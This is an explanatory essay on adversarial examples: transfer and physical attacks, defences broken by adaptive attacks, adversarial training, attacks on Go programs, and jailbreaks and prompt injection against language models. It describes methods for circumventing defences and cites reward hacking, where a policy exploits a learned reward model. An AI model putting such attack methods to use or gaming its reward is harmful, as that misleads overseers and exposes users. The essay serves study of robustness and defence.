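A gradient attack needs the network's weights, and a company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep them secret. Transfer offered a way round this. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture sets out the attack in four steps:

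1. Send inputs to the target model and record its answers.
2. Train a substitute model to give the same answers.
3. Use the substitute's gradient to make adversarial examples.
4. Send those examples to the target.

Biggio and colleagues had used a surrogate in this way in 2013, on detectors they had trained themselves. By 2016, according to Goodfellow, researchers had fooled classifiers trained and hosted through services run by Amazon, Google and the start-up MetaMind. The target did not have to be a neural network, or even have a gradient. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow credited the method of copying the target to Papernot and colleagues (2016). He explained that attackers who copy the target can improve their odds by sending it more inputs, while those who train a surrogate on unrelated data depend partly on luck.

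Attackers who can't send the target any test inputs can still improve their chances by altering an image until it fools several of their own networks at once. Goodfellow reprinted results from Liu and colleagues (2016), who altered images to fool four of five ImageNet networks and then tested them on the fifth. The network left out labelled between 0 and 6 per cent of the images correctly. In his caption, Goodfellow describes five substitutes and a 100 per cent success rate, which is slightly better than the numbers he printed. The distortion was about 0.07, roughly ten times the average that had fooled AlexNet in 2013, so these attacks were more reliable but changed the images more.

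Other researchers showed that adversarial examples also work in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues (2016) fooled a classifier with adversarial images that it received through a camera. This result was not obvious, because a slight change of angle or lighting alters pixel values by more than many perturbations do. In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues made a stop sign that a classifier misidentified. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture slides also describe attacks on self-driving cars that he labelled "hypothetical", such as an object that a car mistakes for open road.

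Physical attacks have since become a separate specialty. The Waseda group keeps a separate list of papers on the security of self-driving cars, drones and robots. Its main list for August 2026 includes work on patterned clothing that hides people from detectors and on hijacking robots with a piece of paper.

These results gave researchers a practical reason to study adversarial examples, beyond curiosity about a network's blind spots. They explain why security conferences and companies took an interest, but they don't explain as well why thousands of papers studied small photographs that were never rephotographed after being altered.

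### A score that any defence could claim to raise

Most of those papers use the same test. The attacker may change each pixel of a test image by at most ε, and the network's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly. According to Carlini's *Yet Another Broken Defense*, a strong paper typically claims that its defence is 95 per cent accurate on MNIST when no pixel changes by more than 0.3.

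Goodfellow explained in 2018 why researchers settled on testing networks with images altered by at most ε. A real attacker could send any input, but scoring a network on arbitrary inputs requires the right label for each one, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If ε is small enough, the altered image can keep the original's label. He added that people often misunderstand the purpose of the limit. The changes can be visible, and ε should be as large as possible without changing what the image shows, so that the test covers more inputs.

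The same reasoning guided the choice of how to measure the size of a change. Leaving out the digit 1, the closest two MNIST images of different digits are a 4 and a 9, with a Euclidean distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel has a Euclidean length of 4.8, yet a 4 with that noise is still clearly a 4. A limit on Euclidean length that allows the noise would also allow an attacker to turn a 4 into a 9. If size is measured by the largest change to any pixel, the noise measures 0.3 and the nearest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a limit between the two allows the noise but not the change of digit.

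Goodfellow called this test a "toy game" and compared it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The test gave researchers a clear problem and a single number to report. Researchers could raise that number with a new defence, and others could lower it again with a better attack, so one idea often led to two papers. Of the causes examined here, the test probably did the most to increase the number of papers, though it depended on the attack that took little compute.

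### Defences that did not last

By October 2016 Goodfellow already had a slide listing a dozen failed defences, including adding noise, dropout, combining several networks and removing the perturbation with an autoencoder. He attributed their failure to the order of play. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. But a defender who publishes a method moves first, and an attacker can then design an attack specifically for that method.

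Many defences looked successful because they made the attack fail, but they left the network as vulnerable as before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called the cause obfuscated gradients. The defence denies the attacker a useful gradient, so a standard search finds no adversarial examples even though they exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three types of obfuscated gradients.

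**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search stops. But raising it from 0.37 to 0.38 changes the rounded value from 0.25 to 0.50, and enough changes like that can still flip the label. The attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the resulting image on the real classifier.

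**Stochastic gradients** come from randomised defences, such as shifting each image by a random amount. The gradient then points in a slightly different direction each time the attacker calculates it. The attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random shifts.

**Exploding and vanishing gradients** often occur when a defence passes the image through a network many times to clean it. If each pass multiplies the gradient by 0.1, ten passes shrink it to a ten-billionth of its size. An attacker can replace the repeated step with a simpler function that gives nearly the same output. Flat scores, an accidental case of the same problem, at first protected the neural networks of Biggio and colleagues.

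Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed attack techniques for all three types, tried them on nine defences accepted for ICLR 2018, and got past seven. Their paper came out at the start of February, about three months before the conference. Carlini later wrote in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* that the vast majority of these defences had not improved robustness at all, and that slight changes to the usual attacks were enough to find adversarial examples.

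A simple way to check a defence is to test whether adversarial examples made for another network transfer to the defended one. If they do, but a direct attack with full knowledge of the defended network fails, the defence has probably hidden the gradient without removing the errors.

After 2018, researchers continued to publish defences that were later broken. *AutoAdvExBench* counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, addressed the problem by testing every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In the ranking as it stood in late 2020, two networks from papers at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 classified only 0.28 and 0.26 per cent of inputs correctly under attack. Attacks designed for a particular defence take too long and can't be standardised, so RobustBench restricts which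 kinds of defence it accepts. It doesn't claim that a fixed set of attacks can replace custom ones. The accuracy it measures is always an upper limit, which a better attack might lower.

By 2025, breaking published defences had become familiar enough work that a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do it without human help.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

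The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(w; x + r, y) ].

Here w stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its true label and r for the perturbation, and ‖r‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The inner part looks for the perturbation that raises the current network's loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Globerson and Roweis had set up a similar contest in 2006, with an opponent who deletes features.

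In practice training alternates between the two parts:

1. Take a batch of training images and start each one at a random point within the limit.
2. Raise the loss with several small gradient steps, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value, much as Biggio and colleagues kept their altered PDF files within a limit.
3. Update the weights on the altered images, with their original labels, and go on to the next batch.

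Adversarial training with ten attack steps needs about eleven rounds of backpropagation per batch instead of one. The attack may not find the worst perturbation, so the trained network isn't guaranteed to be robust.

In the earlier example of dogs and cats, the inner maximum would change which feature the network relies on. A faint texture gave the right label 98 per cent of the time and ear shape only 84 per cent, so ordinary training would lead the network to use the texture. If an attacker can shift either measurement by 0.02, the texture is right only about 2 per cent of the time, while ear shape stays at almost 84 per cent. Training against the worst case would therefore lead the network to use ear shape, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 14 percentage points.

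### How far the score has risen

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels. The first three rows below come from RobustBench in late 2020. The last row, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), shows the most robust of the 98 networks in the ranking.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2017) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
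| Best in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

This is real progress on a test that has resisted many false claims. But the leading entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), is two years old, and none of the 98 networks is more recent. MeanSparse adds a step before each activation function in a network that has already had adversarial training. The step blocks small variations around a feature's average value, including some caused by the attacker's changes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two networks have the same architecture, and the rankings may differ only in whether they count add-ons like MeanSparse.

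The loss of ordinary accuracy in defended networks is easy to underestimate because, as Bunzel points out, papers on robustness rarely report what an undefended network would achieve. On CIFAR-10, the 98 defended networks are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap is 17.5 points.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow suggested in 2018 that users compare total errors at the rate of attack they expect. If all errors count equally, the network by Madry and colleagues makes fewer errors than the ordinary one in the table only when more than about 15 per cent of images are adversarial. The threshold for the best network of 2026 is about 1.5 per cent. Bunzel's comparison makes that threshold look too low, because the best ordinary classifier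 reaches 99.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. If that classifier fails on every attacked image, the threshold is about 7 per cent.

More computing power alone seems unlikely to make neural networks as robust as humans. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with network size, training data and computation. Extending the trend, the paper estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

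In a small study, they also found that people gave the original label to only about 90 per cent of the attacked images, because the perturbation had altered the rest so much that the label no longer fitted. The test relies on the assumption that a change of eight brightness levels never alters what a picture shows, which is sometimes false for images of 32 × 32 pixels. A network that scores 75 per cent is therefore about 15 points below human performance, and one that scores above about 90 per cent must be giving some images labels that no longer fit.

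### Easy to score and still unsolved

Much of the criticism of this work comes from the people who built the field. Goodfellow said in 2018 that the toy game was for basic research and irrelevant to most practical purposes. He added that a practical way to measure robustness in more realistic settings would be one of the best contributions anyone could make. In *Making Adversarial ML Practical* (2024), Carlini concluded that a decade of research had had "little practical impact". The largest models of the time used neither adversarial training nor randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

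Part of the trouble is that researchers used one test for several aims. The slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) separate general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack and robustness against practical attacks. A test that limits pixel changes addresses the second. In practice, a thief trying to fool a camera can wear a mask and has no reason to keep every pixel within eight levels of its original value.

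Researchers still have reasons to study the narrow problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it partly as a measure of progress. Programs that outperform people on ordinary images can do no better than guessing under attack, far worse than any human, which suggests that they make decisions differently from people. RobustBench lists other uses of robust networks, such as interpretability and adapting a network to a new task.

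Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, respond more bluntly to the charge that the field chose easy problems. They argue that even the "toy" problems remain largely unsolved, and they see little hope for broader, vaguer ones if researchers can't make progress on a small problem with exact rules. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the field should have moved on sooner, but it doesn't show that solving the toy problem would help with the others. Rando and colleagues themselves call resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

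They mainly argue that the field has already moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They compare older attacks on classifiers with jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards so that it produces harmful text. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a program can check. Deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score and still miss the harmful outputs that the judge misses.

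The search is harder as well. An attacker can change pixel values gradually in the direction of the gradient, but can't do the same with words. There is also no limit on how much the attacker can change the input, because the model should never produce the harmful text whatever the input. In early 2025, human experts still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did. In image research, programs had reliably beaten people at finding the worst case, which made it possible to refute seven defences within weeks. Many leading language models also run on company servers and change without notice, so a second group may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

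Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the new problems are harder because they are real, and that researchers could invent toy versions of them. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images, since a model that must never explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to decide when the answer is appropriate. They reply that people can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

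They recommend that every paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding. An attack that could do clear and immediate harm is worth reporting even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific work, they advise choosing small, formal problems again, as the field did when it limited how far an attacker could change a pixel.

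## Why the errors came to count as a safety problem

The 2013 paper treats adversarial examples as a puzzle about how neural networks generalise, and mentions neither attackers nor safety. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm, began studying the subject in 2016. They feared that a system could do well in every test and still fail badly once something began to look for its weaknesses. Image classifiers provided the first clear cases, and some of the best evidence now comes from programs that play the board game Go.

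### Who made the link

Amodei, Olah and colleagues made an early published link between adversarial examples and AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that follows from poor design, and set security aside as a separate topic. Adversarial examples come up in their discussion of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. They noted that if a neural network calculates the reward, adversarial examples may exist for that network too. They suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy, but expected it to help with only some kinds of reward hacking.

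OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), written by Goodfellow and five others, made the link much more directly, calling adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term". Safety researchers usually asked how to control systems far more intelligent than people, and nobody had such a system to experiment on. Adversarial examples showed that simple existing algorithms already behaved in ways their designers did not intend.

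Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) had extended the attack from labels to actions. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Small changes to the screen image made a program playing the video game Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved it up. In May, Krakovna's *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (2017) reported on the new attacks for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. She worried about self-driving cars failing to recognise pedestrians.

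By 2021, adversarial examples were an established topic in AI safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) divided the field into four problems and listed robustness first, covering both rare events and deliberate attacks. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, introduced adversarial examples to policymakers in a series called "Key Concepts in AI Safety". These publications show when the link between adversarial examples and safety became public, but someone may well have made it earlier in conversation.

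### The argument and its premises

The safety argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Good average performance does not limit how badly a system can behave in the worst case.
2. Something will search for the worst case, either an attacker or another system that is optimising against a learned model.
3. So worst-case failures matter even before anyone has seen one.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates the first premise with a system that fails once in a billion uses. In a million random tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1 per cent. A tester would need about three billion trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. An attacker can also choose inputs unlike any in the test set. The premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether a particular system has such failures or how hard they are to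 find.

The second premise is obvious for a spammer. It needs more explanation when nobody intends any harm. Suppose engineers want a system to write good answers but can't check every answer themselves. They train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer, and then train a policy to write answers that score well. If r̂(x) is the reward model's score for answer x, the policy's training is a search for

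x* = arg max r̂(x).

Suppose the reward model rates answers from 0 to 5 and is right about all but one in 10,000, a worthless answer to which it gives 10 points. Its average error on randomly chosen answers is only 0.001 points, so it would pass almost any test. If the policy writes 100 random answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of ending up with a worthless answer is about 1 per cent. If it writes 100,000, the chance rises above 99.99 per cent, even though the reward model is just as accurate as before.

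This is close to what Szegedy and colleagues did with photographs. In both cases, the search is for an input to which a fixed network gives an undeserved score. But the policy does not have to intend to deceive anyone or keep its answers close to an ordinary example. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the learning system has an "adversarial relationship with its reward function", and that once it has found an easy way to a high score, it has no reason to stop using it.

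Hendrycks and colleagues made the comparison with adversarial examples explicit, and recommended that engineers regularly test learned reward functions for loopholes. They cited a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The reward in that game was the game's own score, not a neural network's prediction. The case shows that a policy can exploit flaws in its reward, and the work on images shows that trained networks tend to have flaws. Together they make the second premise plausible for learned rewards, but they don't show how often a policy will find such a flaw.

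The conclusion also depends on timing and on how much harm a failure could do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense finding that engineers make about 75 per cent of a system's most critical safety decisions early in its development. If that holds for AI, a failure will be expensive to fix by the time it appears. But a failure gives little reason to worry if it does no harm or would take too much effort to find. The argument is strongest for systems that can do serious damage and that an opponent can probe easily.

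### Who needs an invisible change?

Most research on defences used a narrower test than this argument requires, in which the attacker could make only a slight change to a given test image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), five researchers, including Goodfellow, objected that they could find no real security problem that matched this test. They sorted attackers by what each attacker is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

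| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | No compelling example found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries certain content | Spam or working malware |
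| Anything at all | A false face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match gladly put up with odd cropping, so the pirate doesn't need to hide the change. Attackers might prefer a subtle change in some of the other cases, because people would take longer to notice it. But if a subtle attack failed, they could still try a cruder one.

Gilmer and colleagues particularly criticised the stop sign example, the most common one in papers on defences. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Someone avoiding speed cameras can likewise buy a clear spray that is meant to overexpose photographs of a number plate.

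They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. They also showed that a defence may give little protection against changes it wasn't designed for. The best defended network for MNIST digits at the time resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When the attacker could alter the background without limit, but not the strokes of the digit or their immediate surroundings, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked. Half the time this took six tries or fewer, and the attacker needed no information about the network.

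Goodfellow co-authored the paper but disagreed with part of it. His co-authors assumed that a classifier with more errors on ordinary images is less secure. He replied that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny share of all possible images, yet a single one of those images fools most undefended networks.

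### A test that models still fail

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* answers the objection by treating small changes as a minimum standard. Its authors, Goodfellow again among them, agreed that resisting small changes does not make a model safe from realistic attacks. But they thought that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The reasoning is simple if the attacker's options T include all the small changes S:

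max over S of the loss ≤ max over T of the loss.

If attackers control the whole input, a wider choice of changes can't make their best result worse. This applies to someone who uploads an image file to a website and so controls every pixel, but not to someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, because the camera, the weather and the viewing angle also affect the pixels. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the standard rules make the attacker too weak by allowing only small changes, and too strong by giving complete control over the input.

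Mangal and colleagues still called resistance to small changes a "minimal requirement" where security is critical. Even where there is no attacker, they regard robustness as necessary for a model to base its answers on features people would accept as reasons. A network that labels a picture "dog" because it contains a tennis ball is relying on the wrong feature.

Mangal and colleagues also defended certification, which aims to prove that no attack within the limit ε can succeed. A sound certifier approves an input only if no change within ε, including any attack devised later, can alter the network's answer. The system can decline to answer for any other input. Certification would end the cycle of broken defences, but only for changes within ε. The researchers conceded that few practitioners use certified defences.

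The objection by Gilmer and colleagues is therefore right about the standard test but does little to weaken the safety argument. Neither premise of that argument requires the worst input to look like an ordinary one. A policy that exploits a reward model is not limited to ordinary-looking inputs, and neither is a pirate or a spammer. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. They encouraged research on visible attacks and on attacks the defender does not know about in advance, and warned against focusing too heavily on any one simplified problem. Gilmer and colleagues had asked anyone who claimed to be improving security to broaden their work in the same way.

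### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak player

Researchers can test the argument in Go without limiting the size of a change. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player loses any group of stones that the opponent completely surrounds. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

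In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo using only legal moves. During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in any position, but it had no access to the weights and so could not compute gradients through them. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so training rewarded it for exploiting KataGo's particular weaknesses rather than for playing well in general.

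Training the first adversary took about 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all of the next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and it exploited a different weakness.

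This second adversary forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's own stones make a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not take them. Its network typically gives it a better than 99 per cent chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

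These results support both premises. KataGo was superhuman on average, but at its worst it made a blunder that an amateur would avoid. People had used the program heavily since 2019, as a playing partner and to analyse games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took a search aimed at KataGo, and that search needed a lot of computation. The second adversary used about 14 per cent as much as KataGo's own training.

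### How the Go defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such a ring. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

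In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on hand-made positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which the adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The third was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks process local patterns. The table shows how often new adversaries won. The 27 per cent comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

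| Defence | New adversary | Visits by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Offers a trap that has no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
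| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

No defence withstood every new adversary, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but the defended networks had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspected the training method. A program that learns by playing copies of itself rarely faces a style of play it would never choose itself.

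The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table almost always lost when the defender searched more, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, notes that new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on the undefended program. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. If attacks could be found faster, KataGo could train against many more of them, and with enough training its defences might catch up with the attacks.

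Go should be an easy case for robustness. The program is much better than any human, the rules allow few moves, and it trains entirely by playing against an opponent. Its failure suggests that greater ability alone won't make other systems robust. Wang and colleagues more cautiously allowed that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The results are also weak evidence about the scale of the danger, because losing a game of Go harms nobody.

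### Language models and the cost of an attack

Language models meet the conditions of the safety argument more fully, because millions of people can send them inputs, some of those people want harmful answers, and developers increasingly let the models act on a user's behalf. Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that models still failed on adversarial inputs after extensive training on human feedback. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported overcoming twelve recent defences for language models, most of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The original papers on most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. As with images, attackers who adapted to a defence usually got past it.

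Government institutes and developers now describe robustness as a matter of degree. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that the expert time needed had grown about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, at least for one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to mislead the model reading it, would probably never be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams, which people try to make rarer and less harmful without expecting to eliminate them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers attacks on image classifiers and language models in one taxonomy, which it updated in March 2025.

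Tseng and colleagues had taken a similar approach when they defined robustness for Go, which has no equivalent of a change per pixel. Their three standards were that a program should not make game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid, that training an adversary that beats it should take a great deal of computation, and that it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. The second standard resembles the institute's measure of expert time, because both reflect how much effort an attack takes. Lowd and Meek had measured the effort needed to attack spam filters in 2005.

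An estimate of the resources needed to attack a model is more useful to a developer than the label "vulnerable", which would apply to nearly every model. Developers can use it to track whether safeguards are improving and to compare the resources an attack requires with what an attacker might gain. But the estimate is based only on attacks people have tried. Someone may find an attack that requires fewer resources, and once an attack is public, others can use it with almost none.

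### What carried over from images

Most importantly, later work kept the optimised input, which a search produces using the model's responses. The search no longer needs an input gradient, as the Go adversaries show.

The attack also worked against other Go programs. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

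Researchers also kept the rule that a defence must be tested against attackers who know how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* bases this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Older attacks are a very weak test of a new defence, because their designers adapted them to earlier defences. For example, KataGo's first defence looked like a complete success until the adversary trained against it.

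The 2013 photographs were striking because the changes to them were imperceptible, but the attacks on Go programs and language models did not share this feature. Both Go players can see the ring of stones, and a user who sends a message to a language model has no reason to make it look like someone else's. The image tests also needed small changes to keep the correct answer the same, which is unnecessary in Go because the rules determine who has won.
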